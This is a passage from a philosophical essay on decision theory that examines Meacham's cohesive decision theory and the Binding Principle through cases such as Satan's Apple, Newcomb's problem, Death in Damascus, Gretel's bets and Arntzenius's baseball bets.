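Meacham limits the test to the agents described earlier, who expect to conditionalize, to keep their utilities and to follow their rule, because no rule should have to pass from every perspective. The last condition excludes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but thinks she will drink if she goes. Evidential decision theory recommends that she stay at home because she expects to lapse, yet it ranks the plan "go and don't drink" above the plan "stay at home", because it ranks plans by how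 good it would be to carry them out.

Both versions of standard theory fail the test even for agents who meet all three conditions. Evidential decision theory fails in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. Once the agent has seen the contents, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever she saw, so she takes both if she follows the theory. The predictor foresees this, so she typically finds only the $1,000. Before she looks, the theory ranks the plan of taking one box whatever she sees far above the plan of taking both, since people with the one-box plan typically find $1 million. Causal decision theory fails in Satan's Apple, where it ranks the plan of taking only the first hundred slices well above the plan of taking them all.

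If these agents could bind themselves, the mismatch would disappear. The evidential theorist would commit to one box before looking, and Eve would commit to a finite number of slices. The Binding Principle therefore implies that neither failure counts against the theory. This is harder to accept than the excuse for Eve's bad luck, because the same rule ranks a plan highest and then forbids the agent to carry it out, even though her utilities have not changed and nobody has deceived her.

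It is unsettled how much a failure of this kind should count against a decision theory. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that it does count, and uses it against many alternatives to expected utility theory. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Choosing How to Choose*, expected utility theory in Savage's style always approves of its own way of choosing. The apparent conflict with Meacham's result comes from a difference in settings. Pettigrew's agent is unsure which decision problem she will face, whereas in Meacham's cases either a predictor responds to how the agent will choose, or the agent faces infinitely many choices whose outcomes are linked.

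### Death in Damascus

The principle would also protect causal decision theory from a complaint about instability. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes in full Gibbard and Harper's example, which adapts an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, as Death had expected all along.

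Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Weeks in advance, Death made a highly reliable prediction of where the man would be and wrote that city's name in an appointment book. The man will die if and only if he is in that city. Should he stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo?

Suppose survival has utility 10 and death 0, and the prediction is 95 per cent reliable for either city. If he becomes sure that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that the book says "Aleppo" rises to 0.95. By causal decision theory, going to Aleppo is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and staying in Damascus is worth 9.5. If he instead becomes sure that he will stay, the figures swap. A decision is *unstable* when, whichever available act the agent assumes he will perform, some other act has a higher expected utility.

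Evidential decision theory avoids this problem. It assigns 0.5 to each city, so he is indifferent. He cannot find Damascus better on the assumption that he goes to Aleppo, because that would require credences conditional on his going to both cities, which are undefined.

Gibbard and Harper think we should expect instability here, since any reason the man has for thinking he will go to one city is a reason for going to the other. Armendt agrees that the instability is not a problem for causal decision theory. If the man keeps revising his beliefs in light of his deliberation, then under plausible assumptions he settles on a probability of one half for each city. The two acts are then equally good, and he can pick either. Schwarz objects that this model of deliberation becomes implausible if someone can predict how the man's indecision will resolve.

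Arntzenius, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, takes a less relaxed view in *No Regrets* (2007), where he holds that foreseeable regret about one's own choices is a mark of irrationality. In a case he borrows from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead, but not if he dies too. He gives himself a 1 per cent chance of being a psychopath, so pressing has an expected utility of 8.9, against 0 for not pressing. But only a psychopath would be likely to press the button. Once Johnny is sure he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath jumps to 0.9 and pressing looks terrible. If he becomes sure he won't press, pressing looks attractive again. Arntzenius concludes that causal decision theory needs revision. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, still describes the proper causal response to pure instability as an open problem.

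Meacham does not find the original case very worrying, because the man ends up in one city or the other and the instability makes no difference to his behaviour. He is more troubled by a version with many steps, which he credits to Reed Richter.

### The traveller who keeps turning back

In this version the man starts halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each. He chooses the direction of every step. If he is still in the desert when night falls in five hours, Death's jackals will eat him, which is a much worse way to die. He is also thirsty, tired and hungry, so he wants to arrive soon.

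Suppose he sets out for Aleppo. As he gets closer, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and hence that Death is waiting there. Damascus now looks better, so he turns round and walks towards it until, by the same reasoning, he turns back. He goes back and forth until he has just enough time to reach a city, and then walks to the nearer one. By following causal decision theory he has spent four extra hours in the desert, and he could have foreseen this.

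Meacham stipulates that after each step there is some chance that the man involuntarily takes another in a random direction, then perhaps another. Being nearer to Aleppo therefore makes him more likely to end up there, so his confidence would rise as he walks even though he can predict that he will turn back.

If the man could bind himself, he would choose a city and walk straight to it. The Binding Principle therefore implies that the wasted hours do not count against causal decision theory. The principle helps less with the instability itself. In the original case the man has a single choice, and binding himself to go to Aleppo amounts to going. As soon as he settled on it, binding himself to stay in Damascus would look better. Johnny is in the same position with his button. Binding prevents only the losses from repeatedly acting on an unstable preference. Arntzenius's complaint about foreseeable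 regret also applies to agents who can bind themselves, so the principle does not answer it.

### The parallel with mixed acts

Meacham's argument against the principle starts from Harper's 1986 proposal that mixed acts could restore stability. A *mixed act* is a probability distribution over the ordinary or "pure" acts, so it leaves the choice among them to chance. The chances are independent of the possible outcomes of those acts. Suppose the man can toss a fair coin to choose his city, and Death cannot predict how it will land. His chance of survival is then one half. Resolving to toss it gives him no evidence about which city is in the book, so neither city looks better than tossing.

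People seldom carry suitable chance devices, so a defender cannot reply that mixed acts are always available. Restricting decision theory to agents who have mixed acts would leave everyone else without guidance. A defender might instead adopt the Mixed Acts Principle. Under this principle, ordinary agents do face unstable decisions, but a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents without mixed acts.

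Meacham rejects this principle because adding the coin changes the case. The man originally had two acts, and now he has infinitely many, one for each way of weighting the coin. Death is also less powerful because she cannot foresee the toss, so a man who was almost certain to die now has an even chance of living. A mixed act would be good to have, but so would omniscience, and we do not ignore a rule's bad results just because an omniscient agent would avoid them.

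He then applies the same reasoning to binding, since adding binding acts also produces a different decision problem. Even if Eve would have been fine had she been able to bind herself, that is a different situation, and it does not make her treatment in the actual one any less problematic.

Arntzenius himself accepts a similar premise in *No Regrets*. He considers interpreting a mixed decision as the use of a chance device, but objects that this would be "a different decision situation" with uncountably many pure acts. He tentatively treats a mixed decision instead as the credences a rational agent has about her own acts when she finishes deliberating. Armendt also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it. Neither is discussing binding, but anyone who objects to adding a chance device on these grounds needs a reason not to object to adding a means of binding oneself.

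Meacham suggests that people may find the two principles plausible because they confuse them with weaker ones, which he calls "ought implies can" principles. On the weaker principle for mixed acts, a decision rule's failure to avoid a counterintuitive result is no demerit if *no* rule can avoid it without mixed acts. The weaker principle for binding replaces mixed acts with binding. He accepts both weaker principles, but they do not help standard theory, because evidential decision theory avoids instability without mixed acts, and cohesive decision theory keeps agents out of disasters like Eve's without binding. Meacham thinks that the plan-based theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen also avoid such disasters without binding.

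### How close is the parallel?

The coin gives the man an even chance of survival, which he could not otherwise have, by exploiting a gap in Death's foresight. A binding act, by definition, leads only to an outcome that the agent would have reached by following some plan. Eve can already end up with exactly ten slices by taking ten and refusing the others as they come, so binding just gives her a shorter way to do it.

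This weakens the charge that binding changes the subject, because the possible results stay the same, but it also weakens the excuse. The man without a coin can truly say that no sequence of acts open to him offered an even chance of survival, while Eve cannot say anything similar about staying in Eden.

The parallel is also imperfect in a way that favours the Binding Principle, because the theory's followers value the two kinds of act differently. In Arif Ahmed's (2014) example, the man may pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose for him. If he is undecided and thinks either city equally likely to be in the book, causal decision theory gives each city a value of 5 and the coin 5 minus the fee, so he has no reason to pay. Schwarz's *Dicing with death* replies that this calculation ignores how his beliefs shift as he deliberates. But if Death can foresee how he would break a tie,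 though not how the coin would land, then no decision and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward". So a causal decision theorist may have a mixed act available and still not settle on it.

If Eve foresees that she will otherwise take every slice and end up with −9, committing herself to taking only the first ten is worth nearly ten units more, so she would give up a lot to be able to bind herself. On her theory, she should bind herself in that case, but not in every case. Meacham notes that even when Satan offers her binding acts at every slice, standard theory no longer requires the choices that lead to disaster but still permits them. For example, if she is always confident that she will bind herself at the next slice, she sees no need to do it now.

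### Blaming the rule or the options

Arntzenius and colleagues could answer the charge that they change the case by saying that they do so only to identify the cause of the disaster. A decision rule only ranks the acts available to an agent. At slice 11, Eve can take the slice or refuse it, and taking it is better whatever else she does. Neither act settles what she will do with the later slices. If we add an act that does and keep the same rule, she stays in Eden, which indicates that the lack of such an act caused her ruin. On this reply, the rule is no more at fault than a doctor who prescribes the best drug available.

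Eve could also stay in Eden if her options were the same but her rule ranked plans, because such a rule permits her to stop after finitely many slices. Her fate therefore depends on both the rule and her inability to bind herself, so comparing her with an Eve who can bind herself cannot clear the rule of blame. The doctor's case is different, because no other way of choosing from the cupboard would have cured the patient.

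A defender of standard theory can still object that a rule permitting Eve to stay in Eden avoids one counterintuitive result by accepting another. To stay, she must refuse infinitely many slices, and each refusal leaves her with less apple and protects her from nothing. Meacham does not deny that his preferred rules have counterintuitive consequences. He concludes only that Eve's ruin counts against standard theory, which might still be the best theory overall.

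The remaining dispute is whether Eve can stay in Eden. She can do so over the two minutes, since she can make each required refusal when its time comes, but she cannot bring it about at any one moment, just as advisor 37 cannot decide for the others in their cubicles. Arntzenius and colleagues need "can" to mean what she can bring about at one moment, and their view that rational criticism applies only to particular decisions supports that reading.

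On that reading, however, the Binding Principle is unnecessary. If Eve is right to take each slice given the acts available to her, standard theory's requirement that she do so needs no excuse, even if no one could ever bind themselves. Someone who doubts that she is right to take each slice will not be reassured to learn that she would have bound herself if she could.

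## How does cohesive decision theory choose an act?

Refusing a slice always leaves Eve with less apple, so any reason she has to refuse must come from something other than the slice itself. For Meacham, it comes from the commitment she would have wanted to make. His cohesive decision theory requires an agent to perform the act that she would have bound herself to if she had been able to. She does not need that ability, an earlier plan or unusual willpower. Like standard theory, the rule prescribes an act to an agent in a situation.

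To apply it, we list all the comprehensive strategies, or complete plans, and give each a score called its cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ), summing over all possible worlds wᵢ

CS is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with the plan. Her initial credences, ic, are roughly those she ought to have before she has any evidence, and iu is her initial utilities. To choose an act, we take a plan with the highest score and find the act it prescribes for her present situation.

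What the agent has learned since the start affects which part of the best plan applies to her, but not the ranking of plans. Take the walker with the umbrella, and treat her credences before the forecast as her initial ones. Her best plan is to carry the umbrella only after a forecast of rain. When she hears a dry forecast, she follows the part of the plan for that case and leaves the umbrella behind, without ranking the plans again.

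### Conditioning or imaging on a plan

The expression ic(w : CS) is a placeholder, as in the standard formula. In the evidential version of cohesive theory, it stands for the agent's initial credence in w conditional on her following the plan. In the causal version, it stands for her initial credence in w imaged on her following the plan. The two versions agree about the walker, because her plans neither influence the weather nor provide evidence about it.

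The evidential and causal versions disagree about a case in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Never smoking is good evidence that one lacks the lesion, so the evidential version can favour a plan of never smoking, even though following it would give up the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer. For this reason, Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that a cohesive theorist should choose the causal version.

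Greene also wants a decision theory to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but the causal version does not always do so. A plan can affect the prediction only if the predictor has not yet made it, and an agent who sets aside all her evidence does not know whether the predictor has. Let p be her initial credence that the prediction is still to come, and suppose the predictor is almost perfect. The one-box plan gains p × $1,000,000 through its effect on the prediction but gives up the $1,000 in the other box, so it is the better plan only if p is above 0.001. Greene doubts that anyone could specify such a credence, and objects that the theory's advice should not depend on it.

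### When the best plan consists of the best acts

In the walker's case, ranking plans gives the same advice as ranking acts. To see how general this is, suppose an agent will make exactly one of the observations E₁ to Eₙ and then act. A plan assigns an act aₖ to each observation Eₖ. In a well-behaved case, its score is a weighted sum:

CoEU(plan) = ic(E₁) · EU₁(a₁) + … + ic(Eₙ) · EUₙ(aₙ)

Here EUₖ(aₖ) is the expected utility of aₖ, calculated with the credences she will have after observing Eₖ. If another act's expected utility is higher by d, substituting it for aₖ raises the plan's score by ic(Eₖ) × d and changes none of the other terms. A plan that assigns a best act to every observation is therefore a best plan. Conversely, every best plan assigns a best act to each observation with a positive initial credence. An observation with an initial credence of zero adds nothing to the sum, so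 a best plan can assign any act to it.

A case is well behaved if it meets three conditions:

- The number of possible observations is finite.
- The agent conditionalizes and keeps the same utilities, so her later evaluation of each act matches the one implicit in her initial credences.
- What the plan prescribes after one observation makes no difference to the probability of the others or to her prospects after them.

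The same sum supports conditionalization itself. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) describes Brown's approach, which scores an updating rule by the acts it leads to. The rule's utility in a world is the utility of the act an agent would choose there if she maximized expected utility using the credences the rule requires. An updating rule therefore works like a plan, since it determines an act for every observation. Conditionalization leads the agent to an act that makes each term of the sum as large as possible, so no other updating rule can score higher.

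Predictors violate the third condition. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent sees either a million dollars or an empty box. If the predictor is 95 per cent reliable, seeing the million has a weight of 0.95 on the plan of always taking one box and 0.05 on the plan of always taking both. In the evidential version, this difference matters far more than the $1,000 that the one-box plan gives up after either observation.

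### Betting against the predictor

If the three conditions hold at every stage of a finite series of choices, we can reach the same result by working backwards from the last choice. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, defines Dynamic Consistency as the principle that an agent could rationally choose a plan in advance if and only if she could rationally carry out each of its steps. One might expect the principle to hold for any agent who conditionalizes, keeps her basic desires and knows that she will choose rationally.

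Arif Ahmed's case of Newcomb Insurance suggests otherwise for causal theories. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if and only if the predictor predicted that the agent would take one box. After choosing her boxes, but before seeing inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25.

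Say that the predictor made the prediction before she was born, so no plan of hers can affect it, and that her initial credence in a one-box prediction is 0.6. Whatever she does, she is 95 per cent confident that the predictor foresaw it. Her four plans then have these payoffs and scores in dollars:

| Plan | One box predicted | Both predicted | Causal score | Evidential score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
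| One box, bet on accuracy | 125 | −75 | 45 | 115 |
| One box, bet on error | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet on accuracy | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet on error | 175 | −25 | 95 | −15 |

The evidential version of cohesive theory recommends the first plan. The agent takes one box, becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, and bets on the predictor's accuracy. She would also choose these acts if she decided on them one at a time.

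The causal version recommends the last plan. Once she has taken both boxes, she is 95 per cent confident that the predictor foresaw it. Betting on an error is then worth 0.05 × 75 − 0.95 × 25 = −$20 to her, while betting on accuracy is worth $20. The plan still requires her to bet on an error. Changing the initial credence of 0.6 would not lead the causal version to recommend betting on accuracy, because each plan that does so is worse than another plan whatever the prediction was.

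Standard causal theory can do better here. In the version that Schwarz prefers, the agent takes one box and then bets on accuracy. She knows in advance that taking both boxes and betting on an error would pay more if the predictor has foreseen one box. Schwarz replies that this combination is irrelevant to her choice because she never controls both acts at once. At each stage she does as well as she can with the act she controls, and the table misrepresents her situation by treating the two choices as one.

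Schwarz also observes that a plan may maximize causal expected utility only as long as the agent believes she will not choose it. The last plan in the table looks good while she expects to take one box, but bad once she knows she is taking both. Cohesive theory avoids this instability by always using her initial credences. Using initial credences would also stop the traveller in the desert from turning back each time his beliefs about Death's appointment change. In Newcomb Insurance, though, it leads the agent to accept a bet she is nearly certain to lose.

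Other causalists have tried to reconcile plans and acts. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, considers a sequential problem from Jack Spencer in which standard causal theories violate an attractive principle. He attributes the violation to a discrepancy between how causalists usually value present and future acts, and formulates a theory without it.

### Gretel's bets

In the 2004 paper, Gretel loses money on bets that involve no predictor, because her credences are *non-conglomerable*. An agent's credences are non-conglomerable over a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, if there are a claim A and a number x such that her credence in A is below x but her credence in A conditional on each possibility is above x. She can then predict that learning which possibility is true will make her more confident of A, whichever it is.

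This cannot happen with finitely many possibilities. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine someone who is confident that tomorrow will be sunny if it is cold, and equally confident that it will be sunny if it is not, but not confident that it will be sunny. Her credences violate the laws of probability, which require her overall credence in sunshine to be an average of the two conditional ones.

With infinitely many possibilities, the averaging argument can fail. Suppose the angel Gabriel considers every numbered planet equally likely to be the one God picks, and has a credence of 1/2 that its number is odd. God will tell him which of the groups {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12}, and so on contains the chosen planet. Each group has one odd number and two even ones, so Gabriel's credence in an odd number will fall to 1/3 whatever he hears. With groups of five that each had one odd number, it would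 fall to 1/5.

In Gretel's case, a dart has landed somewhere on a square board. Her credence that it landed in a certain very thin vertical strip is below 0.001. The strip contains as many vertical lines as there are points on the rest of the board, so we can pair each line with a single point outside the strip. Gretel will learn which pair contains the dart. If her credence is spread fairly smoothly over the board, then whichever pair she learns, she will think the chance that the dart is on the line is higher than 0.001, so her credence that it is in the strip will go up.

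Arntzenius and colleagues use rounder numbers for the bets. Gretel's credence that the dart is in some region R is 1/3 at the start and will be 2/3 after any report. Before the report she can accept a bet that costs her $3 if the dart is in R and pays $2 otherwise. After the report she can accept a second bet, which pays $2 if the dart is in R and costs $3 otherwise. Each bet is worth a third of a dollar to her when she receives the offer. If she accepts both, she loses $1 wherever the dart is.

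By her initial credences, her main plans have these values:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decline both bets | $0 |
| Accept only the first | 1/3 × (−3) + 2/3 × 2 = 1/3 |
| Accept only the second, whatever the report | 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−3) = −4/3 |
| Accept both, whatever the report | −1 |

The best of these is to accept the first bet and decline the second. A cohesive agent who follows it avoids the sure loss of a dollar, but she loses $3 if the dart is in R, which she gives a probability of 2/3 after hearing the report. By her new credences, keeping only the first bet is worth −4/3 dollars, while adding the second would limit the loss to $1. She still declines the second bet, even though it now looks favourable, because it looked so bad at the start.

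The table leaves out plans that treat different reports differently. With smooth credences, each individual report has an initial credence of zero. A plan of declining the second bet after every report except one, T, therefore has the same score as the plan of always declining. Meacham requires only that an act belong to *a* plan with the highest score, so if Gretel hears T, she may accept the second bet. A similar plan exists for every other report, so the rule, read literally, never requires her to decline, and she can still lose a dollar for certain.

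Gabriel's credences lead to a slightly different problem, because he gives each group of planets an infinitesimal probability instead of zero. Suppose he is told the group and then offered a bet that pays $2 if the number is even and costs $3 if it is odd. A plan to accept after one particular group has an infinitesimal expected gain, and adding a second group increases that gain slightly. But a plan to accept after every group has an expected value of −$0.50. He therefore has no best plan, for the same reason as Eve.

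One could attribute all this to a fault in Gretel's credences. *Expected Accuracy Supports Conditionalization—and Conglomerability and Reflection* (2013) extends a familiar argument for conditionalization to cases with infinitely many things to learn. The argument is that an agent should update in whatever way she expects to make her credences most accurate. The extended version also supports a conglomerability requirement, which Gretel violates.

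Arntzenius and colleagues reject that requirement. They point out that Gretel would satisfy it if she had no credences conditional on claims to which she gives zero credence, as the ratio definition of conditional credence implies. But then we would need another account of how she should update when she hears a report. They admit that their own position lets rational agents violate Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires a person's credence in a claim to equal the credence she expects to have later.

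In the related ticket game, paying in both rounds is certain to lose two cents, so cohesive theory ranks it below declining in both. The theory gives no definite score to paying only in the first round, because the total depends on how we group the possible gains and losses. If we group them by the value of ticket A, the total grows without limit. If we instead pair each outcome with its mirror image, in which the tickets have swapped values, everything cancels except the one-cent fee.

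### Permission to stop

Each of Eve's plans has a well-defined score, but no plan has the highest score, so cohesive theory needs the satisficing clause that Meacham adds to standard theory. The clause permits any option within 1/10ⁿ of a unit of the least upper bound, for some large n. If there is no upper bound, it permits any option worth at least 10ⁿ units.

When applied to plans, with a tolerance of one thousandth for simplicity, the clause requires Eve to take the first nine slices. Leaving out even the ninth would lose her 1/512, which is more than the tolerance. She may take or refuse each slice from the tenth onwards. For example, a plan to take every slice up to the hundredth is good enough, with or without the tenth.

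Meacham states in a note that his theory permits Eve to stop at some point but does not require her to. So it seems that she can take every slice without ever doing something the theory forbids, even though the plan of taking them all has a score of −9. For every slice, there is a good plan that includes taking it. At slice 50, she can point to the plan of taking the first 50 slices, which is within the tolerance, and at slice 51, she can point to the plan of taking the first 51.

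The gap can also arise without satisficing. Fred, who wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often, has many best plans, all of which earn the prize. On any given occasion, saying "0" is part of at least one of these plans, so he may say "0" every time and win nothing.

The literal rule can even do worse than standard theory in a game with two moves. Suppose an agent presses a left or right button today and again tomorrow, and wins a prize if she presses the same button twice. Pressing right on both days is a best plan. Because a comprehensive strategy covers every situation, it must also include an act for tomorrow in case she presses left today. She never reaches that situation if she follows the plan, so the act assigned to it doesn't affect the plan's score. One best plan therefore includes pressing right tomorrow even if she pressed left today. If she has pressed left, the literal rule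 allows her to follow that plan and lose the prize, whereas under standard theory she would press left again.

We can fix the problem in the button game by considering only plans that the agent has followed so far. This does not help with Eve or Fred. When Eve reaches slice 50, the plan of taking the first 50 slices agrees with everything she has already done. Fred can plan at any time to say "1" from the next occasion onwards.

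A stronger repair is to select one plan and choose every act from it. Eve's rule could be to follow the plan with the fewest slices among those within the tolerance. She would get the same answer each time she calculated, so she would take ten slices and refuse the rest. But her utilities give her no reason to select a plan this way, and she ranks taking eleven slices above taking ten. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen instead let an agent's actual plan or commitment determine what the agent should do, which is why Meacham says their theories can oblige Eve to stop.

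The permissive rule is still enough for Meacham's argument against the Binding Principle. Under the story's assumptions, if Eve cannot bind herself, standard theory requires her to ruin herself, but cohesive theory does not. Cohesive theory leaves her about as well off as she would be under standard theory if she could bind herself.

### Using current beliefs and values

The first cohesive formula depends on facts about the agent's past. Two people with the same credences, utilities and options now could have different duties because they started from different credences. The rule therefore lacks the standard form to which Meacham suggests restricting the Binding Principle. He offers a second formula that has this form, because it relies only on the agent's current credences and utilities:

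CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

Each icᵢ is one hypothesis about what her initial credences were, and cr(icᵢ) is her current credence in that hypothesis. The formula scores the plan under each hypothesis, using her current utilities u, and averages the results, weighted by cr(icᵢ). If she has a credence of 0.7 that her initial credence in a coin landing heads was 0.5, and a credence of 0.3 that it was 0.8, then for a plan to bet on the coin, the formula in effect uses a credence in heads of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59.

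The two formulas agree if she is certain what her initial credences were and her utilities have not changed. They differ when her values change. Meacham describes someone who at first cares only about the happiness of sentient beings and later cares only about money. She should go on promoting happiness under the first formula, but follow the plan that is best for making money under the second. Likewise, under the first formula Ulysses should sail past the Sirens even while he longs to join them, but the second formula evaluates his plans by that longing.

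### Plans for more than one agent

Since cohesive theory coordinates one agent's acts at different times, Meacham suggests that a similar rule could coordinate the acts of different agents. A *global comprehensive strategy* assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. He scores these global plans as follows:

GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) · u(wⱼ)

This version assumes there is a single set of credences that everyone with no evidence ought to have. Each oupᵢ is a hypothesis about what those credences are. An agent ranks the global plans by this formula and performs the act that the highest-ranked plan assigns to her.

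The rule gives the advisors in their cubicles a reason to refuse slices. Advisor 37 now looks for a good plan for the whole row, such as one in which the first ten advisors accept and the others refuse, instead of considering only whether his own slice would benefit Eve. But he could also choose the plan in which the first 37 accept, and advisor 38 could choose the plan in which the first 38 do. If all the advisors reason like this, Eve again ends up with every slice. To coordinate, they need to arrive at a shared way of selecting one plan without speaking to each other.

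The formula also uses the utilities of whoever is applying it. This doesn't matter for the advisors, who all want what is best for Eve, but it matters in a prisoner's dilemma. There, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The first prisoner's favourite global plan has her betray while the second stays silent, and the second prisoner's favourite has the roles reversed. If each does her part in her own favourite plan, they betray each other.

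## Do agents who follow the best plan end up richer?

Cohesive decision theory sometimes requires an agent to pass up money she could take. A defender can answer that people who choose this way end up with more money. Philosophers have long used an argument of this kind, named after the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. With the 95 per cent predictor described earlier, one-boxers leave with $950,000 on average and two-boxers with $51,000, and everyone, including the two-boxers, can foresee this.

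Meacham says that if we expect the followers of one decision theory to be generally richer than those of another, we have a prima facie reason to prefer the first theory. But anyone who starts from the premise that rational people choose the act with the highest average return has already assumed evidential decision theory, because the average return on an act, given that someone performs it, is its evidential expected utility. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, avoids this by treating the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of evidential theory do better in Newcomb's problem than followers of causal theory, and the proposed explanation is that they get better advice.

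The standard causal reply, dating back to Gibbard and Harper, is that the predictor rewards irrationality. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 could otherwise have had only nothing, while a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000. Meacham thinks this shows only that the causal theorist's position is consistent. An evidential theorist will deny that the rewarded act is irrational, since she thinks an act that predictably goes with such a reward is the rational one. Greene also objects to the phrase "rewards irrationality", because the predictor fills the box for people she expects to take one box, whether or not that is rational. He thinks that anyone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should admit that rational people end up worse off here.

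Causal theorists have also tried to show that evidential theorists face the same question in other cases.

### Boxes with visible contents

In Gibbard and Harper's variant, the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses, and causal and evidential theory both tell her to take the two boxes. The predictor expects this. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, the agent averages 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $51,000. Someone who would take one box whatever she saw averages 0.95 × 1,000,000 = $950,000, so the "Why aren't you rich?" objection applies to both standard theories.

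Meacham adds a rule that excludes people whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible, such as someone who would take both boxes if she saw the million and one box if she didn't. A person who would take one box only if she saw the million can play, but either prediction about her would come true, and Meacham assumes that the predictor then keeps the million and leaves the box empty. So the million goes to people who would take one box even if they saw it was empty. With a 95 per cent accurate predictor, they find it empty one time in twenty and have to leave the $1,000 behind.

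The evidential version of cohesive theory recommends this plan if the agent's initial credences do not already include the contents. Meacham lists this among the theory's counterintuitive consequences. Arntzenius calls people who take one box after looking "insane", and argues that their wealth hardly shows that they are more rational than anyone else. But Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were evidential theorists, and that many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when the contents were visible.

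Wells illustrates the evidential theorist's difficulty more vividly by letting her look for free or pay a fee not to look. Suppose the predictor is 90 per cent reliable. If she looks, she will take both boxes, and she expects 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000. If she doesn't look, she will take one box, and she expects $900,000. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. A follower of evidential cohesive theory can look, still take one box, and keep the fee.

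David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential theory "commends the ostrich as rational", and used Newcomb's problem as his example. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) say they think the complaint is right but the example doesn't support it, because other theories, including cohesive theory, also recommend taking one box. The theories give different recommendations in the version of the problem with a fee.

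### Ten bets on baseball

Arntzenius, who finds both standard theories unsatisfactory, devised a case in which causal theorists seem to come out ahead. In Meacham's version, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each one. The agent must choose one of two bets on every game:

| Bet | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
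| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 |
| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells an evidential theorist whether she will win or lose it. If she hears that she will win, she backs the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and one on the Yankees pays $1. If she hears that she will lose, she again backs the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 and one on the Yankees costs $2. Over ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, which leaves her $7 down. A causal theorist reasons that the announcement has no causal bearing on the game, so he backs the Yankees every time. He can expect nine wins and one loss, which leaves him $7 up.

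Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. The set-up is certainly odd, because if the Yankees are going to win and the predictor has announced that the agent will lose, she cannot back the Yankees, although both bets are supposed to be open to her.

The complaint about averages is easiest to see with a hundred bets on each team:

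| | Told she will win | Told she will lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bets on the Yankees | 90 × $1 = $90 | 10 × −$2 = −$20 | $70 |
| 100 bets on the Red Sox | 10 × $2 = $20 | 90 × −$1 = −$90 | −$70 |

After either announcement, people who bet on the Red Sox do a dollar better per bet than people who bet on the Yankees. The Yankees bets earn more overall because far more of them come after good news. Wells points out that evidential theory recommends the Red Sox only to an agent who has heard the announcement, and by then she expects to do better with them. Before the announcement, she expects to do better with the Yankees, and the theory recommends them.

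The causal theorist's $7 also depends on an assumption, which Arntzenius makes in a note, that the bettor does not know he is a causal theorist and has no credences about which bet he will place. Wells drops this assumption. Suppose the bettor has heard that he will lose, and let p be his credence that the Yankees will win. By causal theory, backing the Yankees is worth 3p − 2 and backing the Red Sox is worth 2 − 3p, so he should back the Yankees only if p is above 2/3. But given that he will lose, the Yankees win exactly when he backs the Red Sox. So he should back the Yankees only if he is more than two-thirds confident that he will back the Red Sox, and he can't be that confident if he knows that he will follow his theory and that it favours the Yankees. His choice is unstable, like that of the man deciding between Damascus and Aleppo.

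An agent who follows cohesive theory avoids this trouble. If a plan varies with the announcement, then for one of the two results no announcement can be correct, so the entry rule excludes people with such plans. That leaves always backing the Yankees, which scores +$7, and always backing the Red Sox, which scores −$7. She follows the first plan, and knowing this doesn't change the ranking, because the ranking uses her initial credences. About one time in ten, she will bet on the Yankees after an infallible source has told her that she will lose.

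### What binding would change

An evidential theorist who could bind herself would do well in both cases. She would commit to taking one box before she looked, and to betting on the Yankees before any announcement. The Binding Principle excuses bad results that arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves, so under that principle the losses of evidential theorists who cannot do so don't count against their theory.

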